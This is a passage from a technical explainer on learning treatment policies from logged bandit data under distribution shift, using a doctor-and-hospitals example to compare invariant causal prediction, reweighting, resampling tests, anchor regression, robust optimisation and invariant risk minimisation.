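If the regions had supplied equal numbers of records, the two links would have cancelled and the pooled policy would not have used the marker. This cancellation requires exactly opposite links and equal shares, and the shares depend on how many records each hospital happened to send. If the second region had sent two thirds of the records, the pooled policy would have used the marker in the opposite direction and harmed the first region instead.

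How large a majority of the records must come from one region before the pooled policy follows the marker depends on how well the other features predict. In the binary example, if two thirds of the records come from the region with q = 0.9 and one third from the region with q = 0.1, the marker is right for 63 per cent of patients. The earlobes are right for 75 per cent, so the pooled policy follows them and is safe in both regions. It switches to the marker once the first region supplies more than about 81 per cent of the records.

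Adding the hospital's name to the file would let the doctor learn a separate rule for each hospital in the archive. This would solve the problem for those hospitals, but the doctor would have no rule for a hospital that has not sent any records.

### Reweighting the files

Often the doctor does have files from the new region, just no responses. A standard correction for a changed mix of patients, known as covariate shift, is to give each home record with file x the weight

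w(x) = P_new(x) / P_home(x).

Reweighting counts files double if they are twice as common in the new region. The weighted archive then has the new region's mix of files, so its average reward estimates a policy's value there. The estimate is correct if patients with the same file respond to a drug in the same way in both regions. That assumption fails when the link between the marker and the variant changes.

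In the continuous example with α = 0, γ = 1 at home and γ = −1 abroad, the files have the same distribution in both regions, so every weight is 1 and the correction changes nothing.

The binary example is worse. The clues agree for 700 of 1,000 patients at home and for 300 in the second region, so home records with agreeing clues get a weight of 3/7 and those with disagreeing clues a weight of 7/3. The marker was right for 225 of the home patients whose clues disagreed, and these now count as 525. Weighting all four groups in this way gives the following estimates:

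| Policy | Value at home | Estimated value abroad after reweighting | True value abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Follow the earlobes | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Before the correction, the marker policy appeared ahead by 0.15. Afterwards it appears ahead by 0.35, but it is actually behind by 0.65. The correction treats the extra disagreements abroad as patients whose earlobes are misleading, because that is what disagreements usually meant at home. It also makes the estimate for the safe earlobe policy wrong. If the doctor had calculated the weights from earlobe shape alone, they would all have been 1, and that estimate would have stayed at the correct 0.75.

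No other choice of weights would have changed the doctor's decisions. Tagor and colleagues prove a result of this kind for imitation learning, with an example in which a program must choose between two routes. The sheltered route succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and the exposed one succeeds only when there is no wind. During training, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. The program can't see which way the expert is facing and has only a compass, which the wind deflects. Copying the expert's most likely action for each compass reading means following the compass, which succeeds 68.8 per cent of the time in training. When the wind blows three quarters of the time, following the compass succeeds 39.6 per cent of the time, whereas always taking the sheltered route still succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

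The program's training error on each observation depends only on what it does for that observation. If one policy has the lowest error on every observation, it also has the lowest total error under any non-negative weights. This holds even if an adversary picks the worst weights from some set, so several methods designed to withstand a changed mix of situations all return the same compass-following policy. The proof is in supplementary material that reviewers may not have checked, but it is only a few lines long.

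The result concerns copying an expert, and in the example the wind's frequency changes but how it deflects the compass does not. The central step still applies to bandits. If a policy can be any function of the file, the best drug for each file doesn't depend on how common the file is, as the first section noted, so no weights on the files can change it. If the doctor can only use simple rules, such as a single cut-off on one feature, the weights do matter, because they determine which patients the rule should fit best. They still can't change what the archive shows about patients with a given file. Only weights that differ between records with the same file, like those of Kallus and Zhou, can do that, and the files from the new region give no information about how to set them.

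## How can an invariant set be found from logged data?

A doctor without a reliable causal diagram needs to know which hospital each record came from to test whether a set of features is invariant, but merging the records of several hospitals discards that information. If patients on the same drug still respond differently from one hospital to the next after the doctor accounts for those features, the set isn't invariant.

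### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this idea to look for the direct causes of an outcome. They mainly consider the case where no hidden variable influences the outcome and no environment acts on it directly. The outcome then has the same distribution in every environment once all its direct causes are known. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

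1. For every set of features, test whether the outcome given those features has the same distribution in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail, and report the features that all the remaining sets have in common.

One example treats ordinary observations of gene activity as one environment and gene-knockout experiments as the other. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the experiments, so the empty set failed the invariance test. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, there was no significant difference between the environments, so the set containing only that gene passed. The method reports YPL273W as a cause only if every set that passes includes it.

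If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5 per cent of the time, the method reports a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time, however many sets the analyst tests. This is because the true set of causes passes its test at least 95 per cent of the time, and whenever it passes, the features common to all passing sets all belong to it.

In the example with two clues, the empty set and the set containing only earlobe shape are both invariant. Invariant causal prediction returns only the features that all invariant sets share, so here it returns none. This is correct because neither clue causes the response, but the doctor would still like to use earlobe shape. To learn a policy, Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore keep every set that passes the invariance test and choose the one whose policy has the highest estimated reward.

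### Undoing past prescriptions

Logged bandit data add a complication because someone chose the actions. If earlier colleagues used the marker to decide what to prescribe, the path e → X1 → A → R can make a safe feature look unstable, as the third section showed.

Suppose colleagues in both regions followed the marker for 80 per cent of patients and did the opposite for the rest, chosen at random. Of 1,000 patients in each region with the carrier's earlobe shape, 750 are carriers. As before, the marker is right for 90 per cent of patients at home and 10 per cent in the second region. The table covers the patients who received the old drug, which works only for carriers.

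| Received the old drug | Weight | Successes at home | Successes in the second region |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 1.25 | 540 of 560 | 60 of 240 |
| Low marker | 5 | 15 of 60 | 135 of 140 |
| All, unweighted | | 555 of 620 (90%) | 195 of 380 (51%) |
| All, weighted | | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

Without weights, the old drug seems to work much better at home for patients with this earlobe shape, because colleagues gave it mostly to patients with high readings.

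The weights imitate a policy that ignores the marker, in this case "old drug for everyone". Such an imitated policy is called a test policy. Each record's weight is the probability that the test policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that the logging policy chose it:

w = π_S(a | x_S) / π₀(a | x).

Here π_S is the test policy, which may use only the features in the candidate set S, and π₀ is the logging policy. Patients with high readings had an 80 per cent chance of getting the old drug, so their records of the old drug get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Patients with low readings had a 20 per cent chance, so theirs get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Records of the new drug get a weight of 0. With these weights the two regions match, as they should for an invariant set.

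These weights change only which drug the patients received. They keep each region's mix of patients the same, whereas the weights on files in the previous section changed how common each kind of patient was.

### The procedure step by step

Saengkyongam and colleagues build a learning algorithm on this correction. For each candidate set S, it tests invariance as follows:

1. Choose a test policy that uses only the features in S.
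2. Calculate the weight of every record.
3. From each environment's records, draw a smaller sample in which no record appears twice. The chance of drawing a particular sample is proportional to the product of its weights.
4. Merge these samples and fit one regression of the reward on the features in S. Any prediction method will do, from a straight line to a neural network.
5. Subtract the predicted reward from the actual reward in every record, and sort these residuals by environment.
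6. Apply the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the residuals together and checks whether the average rank differs between environments. If the p-value is above the chosen level, such as 0.05, accept S.

The algorithm then learns a policy for each accepted set. It returns to the full records and fits a function f(x_S, a) that predicts the reward from the features in S and the action. The fit minimises

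the sum of (f(x_S, a) − reward)² / π₀(a | x),

averaged first within each environment and then over the environments, so that each environment counts equally. The policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Dividing by π₀ does the same job here as the weights did in the test. Without it, the doctor would conclude from the home records that the old drug works for 90 per cent of patients with the carrier's earlobes, when the right figure is 75.

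Finally, the algorithm estimates each policy's value, for example by cross-validation, and returns the policy with the highest estimate. If no set passes, it returns no policy.

The fitted function approaches the true expected reward as the records accumulate under regularity conditions, mainly that the chosen family of functions contains the true expected reward function and that the logging policy gave every action at least some fixed minimum probability.

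### How many records to draw

The procedure draws a new sample instead of weighting the records because a Kruskal–Wallis statistic depends on how every record ranks against all the others. Weighting works when the quantity of interest is an average over single records, such as a success rate.

*Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) introduced the resampling method. The method forbids repeated records because duplicates can mislead a test. The paper mentions an extreme case, a test of whether any single value occurs with positive probability. Duplicates in the resample would make it look as if such a value exists, even if the original data contained no repeated values.

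If the sample size m is too large, the records typical of the test policy run out and untypical ones fill the remaining places. Thams and colleagues prove that, as the number of records n grows, the test's rejection rate approaches the rate it would have on data collected under the test policy. This requires that m also grows, but more slowly than √n, and that the squared weights have a finite average. They also show that this limit on m cannot be relaxed in general. If m grows as any power of n higher than √n, there are cases where the test eventually rejects a true hypothesis almost every time.

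For 10,000 records, √n is only 100, but this limit is for the worst case, and a larger sample works for many problems. In a simulation with that many records, the rate of false rejections stayed near 5 per cent when m was moderately above 100 and rose only when m was much larger. Thams and colleagues therefore suggest increasing m step by step, checking at each size whether the actions in the sample still follow the test policy, and using the largest m that passes. Saengkyongam and colleagues adopt the same rule.

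Thams and colleagues also give a bound for finite samples, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose the underlying test falsely rejects 5 per cent of the time and the doctor would tolerate 10 per cent. In the example above, the average squared weight for "old drug for everyone" is 3.125, and the bound then allows a sample of three records out of 10,000.

When the weights have a known upper limit, a simpler method from the same paper avoids most of this loss. A bandit that gives every action a known minimum probability always has such a limit. The analyst keeps each record with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, which is 5 in the example. Of 10,000 home patients, 4,000 with a high reading and 1,000 with a low reading received the old drug. The analyst keeps a quarter of the first group and all of the second. The resulting 2,000 records behave exactly like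 data collected under the test policy, so the test keeps its stated error rate at any sample size.

Both methods need the logging policy's probabilities. If nobody recorded them, the analyst can estimate them from one part of the data and run the test on the rest. Thams and colleagues prove that resampling remains valid for large samples if the estimates become accurate quickly enough as the amount of data grows.

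### The choice of test policy

The procedure allows any test policy that uses only the features in S. In principle, they all give the same answer. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove this from their Assumption 4, which has two parts:

- If the reward, given the features in S, has the same distribution in every environment under some policy that uses only S, then S is invariant according to the causal diagram. This is a form of the faithfulness assumption, which excludes exact cancellation between effects.
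- If the distribution is the same in all the environments with training data, it is the same in all the others too.

By the first part, a set that passes under one policy must be invariant, and an invariant set passes under every policy that uses only the set's features. In a linear model, faithfulness fails only for exceptional combinations of coefficients, which would have probability 0 if the coefficients were drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

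The example with two clues is exceptional in this sense, because exactly one drug works for each patient and the variant is equally common everywhere. It shows what can go wrong when the doctor tests the unstable marker. The table gives success rates at home and, after the slash, in the second region:

| Test policy | High marker | Low marker | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
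| Old drug for everyone | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 50% / 50% |
| Follow the marker | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |

The coin toss hides the reversal, as it did in the fourth section, because the opposite results of the two drugs cancel.

If everyone gets the old drug, the success rate for a given reading differs between regions, but the Kruskal–Wallis test does not detect the difference. With equal numbers of records from both regions, the merged regression predicts 50 per cent for every patient. Half of the patients in each region do better than predicted and half do worse, so the residuals have the same distribution in both regions. The difference appears only when the analyst compares residuals among patients with the same reading.

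Following the marker reveals the problem immediately. The merged regression again predicts a 50 per cent recovery rate, but 90 per cent of home patients and only 10 per cent of the others recover.

Saengkyongam and colleagues offer two ways to choose a test policy. The first is to search for the policy that makes a difference easiest to detect. Each candidate policy turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each action, and the search adjusts the weights to make the p-value as small as possible. Because this search could find a chance difference even for an invariant set, the analyst runs it on one half of the records and runs the test on the other.

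The second way, which takes less computation, is to test S once for each action, under the policy that always takes that action, and correct for the number of tests. This prevents the cancellation in the first row of the table but not the failure in the second row.

A different comparison of the regions can prevent the second failure. In one test that Peters and colleagues propose, the analyst fits the regression to all environments except one and checks how well it predicts the one left out. A regression fitted in the second region would predict that the old drug works for 10 per cent of home patients with high readings, but it works for 90 per cent. This test assumes normally distributed errors, so it would need to be adapted for a yes-or-no response.

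The Kruskal–Wallis test can also miss differences between environments that affect only the spread of the reward. These differences don't harm a policy that maximises expected reward, but an analyst who wants to detect them can use a test that compares whole distributions.

### The test in a simulation

Saengkyongam and colleagues tried the test on data from the three-action model in their oracle experiment, again with a logging policy that used both features. They tested all four feature sets (none, X1 alone, X2 alone, and both) with 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000 records in total, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

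The test accepted {X2}, the only invariant set, at a high rate for every sample size. It accepted every other set less often as the number of records grew. Spreading the same number of records over more environments made the test better at rejecting the wrong sets, plausibly because some of the environments were then more likely to differ strongly.

In one of the two settings, the test accepted {X2} more than the expected 95 per cent of the time. Saengkyongam and colleagues attribute the excess to the estimated regression. When they repeated the experiment with the true expected reward instead, the acceptance rate was 95 per cent, as expected.

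These conditions are favourable because the data came from a linear model with one hidden variable and the researchers knew the logging policy. Even so, the wrong sets were accepted only gradually less often as the sample grew, and many hospitals would struggle to supply samples of these sizes.

### When an unstable feature passes

A feature set can pass the invariance test because it is invariant or because the sample is too small to reveal a difference. This ambiguity does more harm in a bandit than in invariant causal prediction, where a wrongly accepted set can only shorten the list of reported causes, so with weak data the method reports few causes. The bandit algorithm picks the accepted set with the highest estimated reward. If a set with an unstable feature is wrongly accepted, the algorithm is likely to pick it because that feature yields such high reward in training.

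In the earlier example's two training hospitals, the marker is right for 90 and 80 per cent of patients. If the test policy follows the marker, the doctor must detect the difference between these two success rates. With 50 resampled records per hospital, a standard comparison of two proportions at the 5 per cent level has about a 29 per cent chance of detecting it. Otherwise the marker passes the test, and the algorithm chooses its policy because its average value in the two hospitals is 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the earlobe policy.

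The doctor needs about 200 resampled records per hospital to raise the chance of detection to 80 per cent. If the sample size had to stay below the square root of the number of records, each hospital would have to supply 40,000 records. If colleagues followed the marker 80 per cent of the time, keeping records at random would require only about 250 from each hospital, because this method keeps every record in which the patient received the drug that the marker indicated.

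The doctor can also reject sets more readily. With 50 records, raising the level of the test from 5 to 20 per cent increases the chance of catching the marker from 29 to 56 per cent, but the test will then wrongly reject the earlobes one time in five. Which error is worse depends on what the doctor would do without the earlobes. Another option is to rank sets by p-value and consider only the highest-ranked, as Saengkyongam and colleagues do with the warfarin records. Even so, in one of their four trials, the algorithm failed to exclude an unstable feature they had planted.

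*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) argues that a guarantee for finite samples requires every non-invariant set to depart from invariance by some minimum margin, and the estimation error to be small enough to detect that margin. In a controlled experiment with eight features and 1,000 records, the theory's predictions held in every run. One prediction was that larger sets containing all the direct causes would also be accepted, so more than one set can be invariant even when the data are good. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative to the test used by Peters and colleagues. Anyone applying these prediction methods to bandit records still has to correct for the logging policy first.

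More records cannot help if the training environments are too similar, a case that the second part of Assumption 4 rules out. If the marker is right for 90 per cent of patients in every hospital that sends records, it passes the test however many records there are. With a single hospital, there is nothing to compare, so every set passes. Invariant causal prediction then returns no causes, which is safe. The bandit algorithm instead becomes ordinary policy learning, and the doctor gets no warning.

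No test on the training records can confirm that invariance will extend to an unseen region. The doctor can only make this more plausible, by seeking out hospitals that differ in ways likely to affect the marker, such as diet or laboratory equipment. The doctor doesn't need to know exactly how they differ. Peters and colleagues require only that the outcome depend on its causes in the same way in every environment.

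The analyst must also choose how finely to divide the records into environments. Treating two similar hospitals as one environment makes comparisons with other environments more precise but hides any difference between the two. Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between statistical power and the number of causes the method can identify.

### Too many sets to test

With d features there are 2^d possible sets, so ten features give 1,024 sets and thirty give about a billion. Each set needs its own test, and searching for the best test policy makes each test slower.

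Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first is to discard features that do not help to predict the reward, for instance with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to 0. With unlimited data, this does not change the result if the best invariant set lies within the reward's Markov blanket, the group of features that, once known, makes all others uninformative about the reward. Screening shortens the list that the invariance test has to cover, but the marker will usually remain after screening because it predicts the reward well in training, so the test is still needed.

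The other shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with no features and considers every set that differs from the current one by a single addition or removal. If any of these sets pass the test, the search moves to the passing set with the highest estimated reward. Otherwise, it moves to the set with the largest p-value. This requires far fewer tests, but the search may never reach the best set.

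Testing more sets also increases the risk of wrongly accepting one. With ten features, 512 of the 1,024 sets contain the marker, and the algorithm can go wrong if any of them passes. The tests are not independent, because they share the same records. A 5 per cent level limits how often the test rejects an invariant set, but it does not limit wrong acceptances.

Researchers have continued to work on reducing and understanding the computation the search needs, mostly for prediction. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) examines how hard the problem is in principle. Checking features one at a time is easy, since the work grows only with the number of features times the number of environments, but checking larger sets is hard. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*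 (2026) describes a 2022 method that avoids listing all sets by checking, for each feature, whether the outcome could still be invariant without it. According to the 2026 paper, that method still takes a lot of computation, and both it and invariant causal prediction can have little statistical power at moderate sample sizes. The paper instead uses mixed-integer programming, a general technique for optimising over yes-or-no choices such as whether to include a feature.

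### Rare actions and empty results

Large weights also cause problems. Suppose colleagues followed the marker for 99 per cent of patients. Under "old drug for everyone", a patient with a low reading who received the old drug has a weight of 100. Random selection then keeps only about 100 of 10,000 records.

A test policy closer to past practice loses fewer records. Colleagues gave each drug to half of their patients overall, so a coin toss matches their overall shares. It lowers the largest weight to 50 and leaves about 200 records. For sets that contain the marker, the doctor can use the colleagues' own policy as the test policy, because that policy depended only on the marker. Every weight is then 1, and all 10,000 records can be used to detect the reversal.

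In this example, the test can therefore still reject the marker when some actions are rare, but the value of the earlobe policy becomes hard to estimate. Of every 1,000 home patients, 300 have clues that disagree, and only about three of those 300 received the drug that their earlobes indicated, so the estimate for the whole group depends on about three records.

Sometimes every set fails the invariance test. In causal discovery, Thams and colleagues then report no causes, while *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) follows the mathematical convention that the intersection of no sets contains everything, so every feature remains a possible cause. The reason for the failure matters more to a doctor than the convention. The hospitals may differ in how common the variant is, in which case no invariant set exists, as the third section explained.

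A poor regression can produce the same result. Suppose the relationship between kidney function and the response is curved, but the analyst fits a straight line. The line will overpredict the response at some levels of kidney function and underpredict it at others. Hospitals whose patients have weaker kidneys will then have different average residuals, so the test will reject {X2} even though it is invariant. A more flexible regression can correct this.

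As an archive grows, the test will eventually reject a set over differences between hospitals that are too small to affect any prescription. In a very large archive, the size of the differences is therefore more informative than the p-value. If the differences are large and a flexible regression doesn't remove them, the doctor can test for effect-invariance instead.

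## What are the alternatives to dropping the unstable feature?

An invariant policy gives up any reward the unstable feature would have added. In the continuous example with β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α = 0, a doctor who ignores the blood marker loses 0.179 per patient in every region where the marker works as it did in the home region. Ignoring the marker is worthwhile only if the link can weaken or reverse far enough, as the strongest guarantee in the third section assumes. A doctor who knows something about how the link may change can often do better.

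### An average instead of a worst case

Suppose the link reverses in a new region with probability p and otherwise stays as it was at home. As the second section showed, the policy learned at home and the policy based on kidney function alone then earn the same on average if p is 27.5 per cent. At that probability, however, neither policy is the best available. A doctor who averages over the two possibilities should estimate the genetic score as

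(1 − p) · X1/2 − p · X1/2 = (1 − 2p) · X1/2.

With p = 0.275, the marker keeps a little under half of its original weight, and the policy chooses action 0 when X2 + 0.225·X1 is positive:

| Policy | Link as at home | Link reversed | Average at p = 0.275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight on the marker | 0.977 | 0.326 | 0.798 |
| Reduced weight | 0.931 | 0.589 | 0.837 |
| Kidney function alone | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

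The doctor would get the same reduced weight by pooling records from the two kinds of region in the proportions 72.5 to 27.5. Pooling failed in the fifth section because the proportions depended on how many records each hospital happened to send. If the proportions match the chances of meeting each kind of region, pooling maximises the average weighted by those chances.

Whether the average is the right goal depends on who bears the losses. A health service that uses one policy in hundreds of regions will get close to the average. But patients in any one region get one of the two outcomes, and those in a reversed region each lose 0.209 compared with the cautious policy.

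The probability of a reversal is also hard to estimate. If one of ten earlier regions showed a reversal, the natural estimate is 10 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The break-even point lies well inside that interval, and the calculation assumes that the next region resembles the earlier ones.

### When the doctor can limit the shift

Sometimes a limit is easier to defend than a probability. A biochemist might argue that diet can weaken the marker's link to the score but never by more than half, so the link g lies between 0.5 and 1. Among rules that give the marker a fixed weight, the rule that is best at g = 0.5 has the best worst case over this range. It gives the marker a weight of 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the policy learned at home. It earns 0.874 at g = 0.5 and 0.972 at g = 1, while the home policy earns 0.871 and 0.977, so the adjustment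 hardly matters. Both policies beat kidney function alone throughout the range. If the range includes 0, ignoring the marker has the best worst case, because at g = 0 the marker is pure noise and any weight on it lowers the reward.

Distributionally robust policy learning uses a more general limit. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed it for offline bandits in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*. Let P₀ be the home distribution of the file and of the responses to both drugs. The method looks for the policy that solves

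max over π of min over P of E_P[R(π)], with D(P‖P₀) ≤ δ.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of how much more likely P makes an outcome than P₀ does. The inner minimum ranges over every distribution within distance δ of home. It equals

max over λ > 0 of −λ·ln E₀[exp(−R(π)/λ)] − λδ,

where E₀ is an average over home patients, so the doctor can calculate it from the archive.

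That convenience has a price. The formula depends only on how rewards vary at home, and it contains nothing about which feature produced them. In the example with two clues, the reward is 0 or 1, so a policy's worst case depends only on δ and on its success rate at home:

| Radius δ | Follow the marker | Follow the earlobes | Same drug for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
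| 1.76 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The region with the reversed marker lies at a distance of 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 from home. A ball with a smaller radius excludes that region, and a ball large enough to include it also includes distributions in which earlobe shape is always misleading, so the earlobe policy looks worse than the marker policy. No radius therefore makes the method rank the earlobe policy higher. When rewards take many values, the method can change the policy because it penalises rewards that vary widely, but it still doesn't distinguish a fragile link from a stable one.

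Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) object in *Invariant Policy Optimization* that methods of this general kind need an advance bound on how far the new setting differs from the old. In the example, even the correct bound can fail to help. The doctor would have to restrict the set of distributions so that only the marker's link can change, which requires much of the knowledge in a causal diagram.

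Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a compromise between ordinary prediction and invariance. It uses outside variables, called anchors, that record where the data came from. If the anchors are region labels, the method chooses the prediction rule that minimises

(average squared variation of the errors within regions) + λ · (average squared regional mean of the errors).

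Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary regression on the merged records. A larger λ penalises rules whose errors differ on average between regions.

Suppose each region's laboratory adds its own constant to the marker, with variance 1 across the training regions, and the doctor predicts a response equal to the genetic score plus noise. If the marker gets weight b, the error's variance within regions is (1 − b)² + b² plus the variance of the response noise, and the average square of its regional means is b². Minimizing the first quantity plus λ times the second gives b = 1/(2 + λ), which falls from 1/3 at λ = 1 to 1/6 at λ = 4 and approaches 0 as λ grows. For a given λ, this rule has the smallest worst-case error over regions whose squared constants are at most λ times the training average.

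Anchor regression protects against shifts in averages, but not against slopes that change sign. In the continuous example with α = 0, every variable averages 0 in every region, so the errors of any linear rule without a constant also average 0. The penalty is therefore zero, and anchor regression returns the merged regression for every λ.

As the third section showed, no invariant set exists when a region acts directly on a hidden cause of the reward. For this case, *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) describes linear predictors that minimize the worst-case error over a class of shifts in the average of a hidden confounder. This works if the data include proxies, which are recorded variables that reflect the confounder.

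### When no subset of the raw features is safe

A safe quantity may be a combination of features rather than a single one. Suppose the laboratory reports only two readings, X2 + X1 and X2 − X1, where X1 is the marker and X2 is kidney function. Neither reading is safe, because both contain the marker. Averaging them gives kidney function, which dropping columns cannot recover. This is normal with images, where the features are pixels.

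Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on the coloured digits, therefore searches for a transformation Φ of the features, called a representation. It minimises the total prediction error over the training environments, but requires a single predictor w, applied to Φ(X), to be the best possible one in each environment separately. Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard, so in practice the method replaces this requirement with a penalty for violating it. On the test images with reversed colours, it reached 66.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary training.

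With few environments, a representation can satisfy the condition by coincidence. Take two training regions with γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, again with β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α = 0, and predict the response to drug 0, which is X2 + U plus noise. Consider the single number T = X2 + X1. The best prediction from T is its covariance with the response divided by its variance, times T:

- With γ = 1, the covariance is 2 and the variance is 3, giving 2/3.
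- With γ = 0.5, the covariance is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25, giving 2/3 again.

T meets the condition although it contains the marker. Apart from the noise in the response, its squared error is 0.67 in one region and 1 in the other, against 1 in both for kidney function, so the objective prefers T. Choosing drug 0 when the predicted response is positive then gives these rewards:

| Prediction rule | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = −1 |
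|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear representation that meets the condition | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0 |
| Ordinary regression on the merged records | 0.977 | 0.873 | 0.360 |
| Kidney function alone | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

The method designed for changing links does worse than ordinary regression in all three regions. If there were a third training region with any other value of γ, T would fail there, and no other weighted sum containing the marker would pass in all three training regions.

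Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) reached more general conclusions of this kind in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear model, the method's success depends on having more training environments than unstable features. For nonlinear predictors, they show that a solution can nearly satisfy the invariance condition in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments that differ enough from the training ones. The method then fails under the large shifts it was meant to handle.

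Sonar and colleagues apply the same principle to actions. They maximise the total reward over the training environments, subject to the condition that one rule for choosing actions from Φ(X) is optimal in every environment. For a one-round bandit, this condition is weaker than it sounds. Φ(X) can be the name of the drug that a policy recommends. Any policy then satisfies the condition if, in every training hospital, patients who receive each recommendation do at least as well on the recommended drug as on the other one.

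In the example with two clues, the marker policy meets the condition on actions when the training hospitals have q = 0.9 and q = 0.8. It also earns the highest total reward, so the objective selects it, but it then scores 0.1 in the region where the marker is reversed. Invariant risk minimisation would have rejected the marker in these hospitals because the best predicted probability of being a carrier differs between them. The condition on actions resembles the argmax-invariance that Saengkyongam and colleagues found too weak for their theorem.

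The condition excludes policies that do harm in at least one training environment. With β1 = β2, a policy that follows the sign of the marker earns 0.564 where γ = 1 and −0.357 where γ = −0.5. Its average across the two regions is positive, so pooling them equally would still favour it over a fixed drug, even though patients in the region where γ = −0.5 would do better with the opposite choice. Sonar and colleagues require a diverse set of training environments and leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

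One algorithm gives each training environment its own policy and acts on the average of them all. Training updates one environment's policy at a time to raise the reward that the average earns in that environment. The tests used tasks that last many steps. In one, a simulated robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. After training with red and green keys, the algorithm earned an average reward of 0.85 with grey keys, compared with 0.80 for a standard method. The gain in consistency was clearer, with a standard deviation across ten training runs of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the standard method.

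In another task, a controller had to ignore 1,000 distracting sensor readings that changed between environments. With ten training environments, its cost was 43.2, compared with 68.8 for ordinary gradient descent, 51.4 for gradient descent with an oversized policy, and 32.1 for a controller that knew the full state. With 100 distracting readings and five environments, the oversized policy did best among the learned policies. In the key task, a key's colour is irrelevant to the reward and shares no hidden cause with it, so the task tests whether a policy ignores a distraction, but not whether it still works when a feature's correlation with the reward changes sign.

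### Using the new region's files

A doctor who has the files of the new patients, but not yet their responses, may be able to tell whether the marker still works. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, turn this idea into an algorithm for prediction:

1. Merge the training data and fit one predictor for each candidate set of features.
2. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment.
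3. Summarise the features of each environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
4. Learn a rule that reads the summary and picks the predictor with the lowest expected error.
5. In a new environment, calculate the summary from the files and apply the rule.

In the paper's running example, the outcome is C1 + C2 + noise, where C1 is hidden, and a proxy X is C1 − C2 + noise. In the doctor example, C1 would be the genetic score, C2 kidney function, and X a marker that depends on both. All noise terms start with variance 1. If the average of C1 rises in a new environment, no set of recorded features is invariant, yet X becomes more useful because it reflects the rise. If X becomes noisy enough, however, using it does harm.

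Let β be the weight that the merged regression gives to the proxy X. If the mean of C1 does not change, the proxy does harm once the variance of X exceeds that of C2 by more than 2/β. A regression fitted in undisturbed environments has β = 0.5, so the proxy should be dropped once its noise variance exceeds 3. The variances of X and C2 can be computed from the files alone.

Zuo and Wang simulated three kinds of shift: a change in the average of C1, extra noise in C2 and extra noise in X. The reference setting had 20 training environments per kind of shift, with 100 records each. These are the average squared errors in the test environments:

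| Setting | Adaptive choice | Always use the proxy | Never use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 2.29 | 3.38 |
| Summary contains only the spread of C2 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 3.38 |
| No shifts in the training environments | 2.42 | 2.42 | 3.83 |
| 5 training environments per shift, very noisy outcomes | 2.80 | 2.49 | 3.52 |
| 5 records per training environment, very noisy outcomes | 3.96 | 3.34 | 4.08 |

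The adaptive method did better than both fixed choices in the reference setting, but worse than always using the proxy when the summary omitted the relevant information or the training data were poor. It gave no benefit when the proxy had never failed in the training environments. The proxy did well on average partly because only one of the three kinds of shift tested can make it harmful.

A more flexible alternative lets every regression weight depend on the summary. Its error in the reference setting was 1.81, lower than the adaptive method's 2.11, because it can reduce the weight on a noisy proxy instead of only keeping or dropping it. It did worse with five or more added irrelevant features, or when the test shifts were much stronger than those in training.

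The real data showed the same trade-off on a small scale. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The adaptive method had an average squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression and 30.37 for the flexible alternative. Anchor regression selected λ = 1 every time, which made it nearly identical to ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44.

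In predicting log income for the 50 American states and Puerto Rico, the adaptive method had an error of 0.6140, the rival method 0.6134 and ordinary regression 0.6165. These differences are far smaller than the variation between groups of states. With a simpler summary, the rival method's error rose to 1.1792, mainly because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, while the adaptive method's error was 0.6152.

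No method of this kind can succeed when the files look the same after a harmful shift as they would after a harmless one. Zuo and Wang give the example of adding equal amounts of noise to C1 or to X. Either change makes X more variable by the same amount, but noise in C1 makes the proxy more informative, while noise in X makes it less informative. The reversal in the continuous example with α = 0 is another such case.

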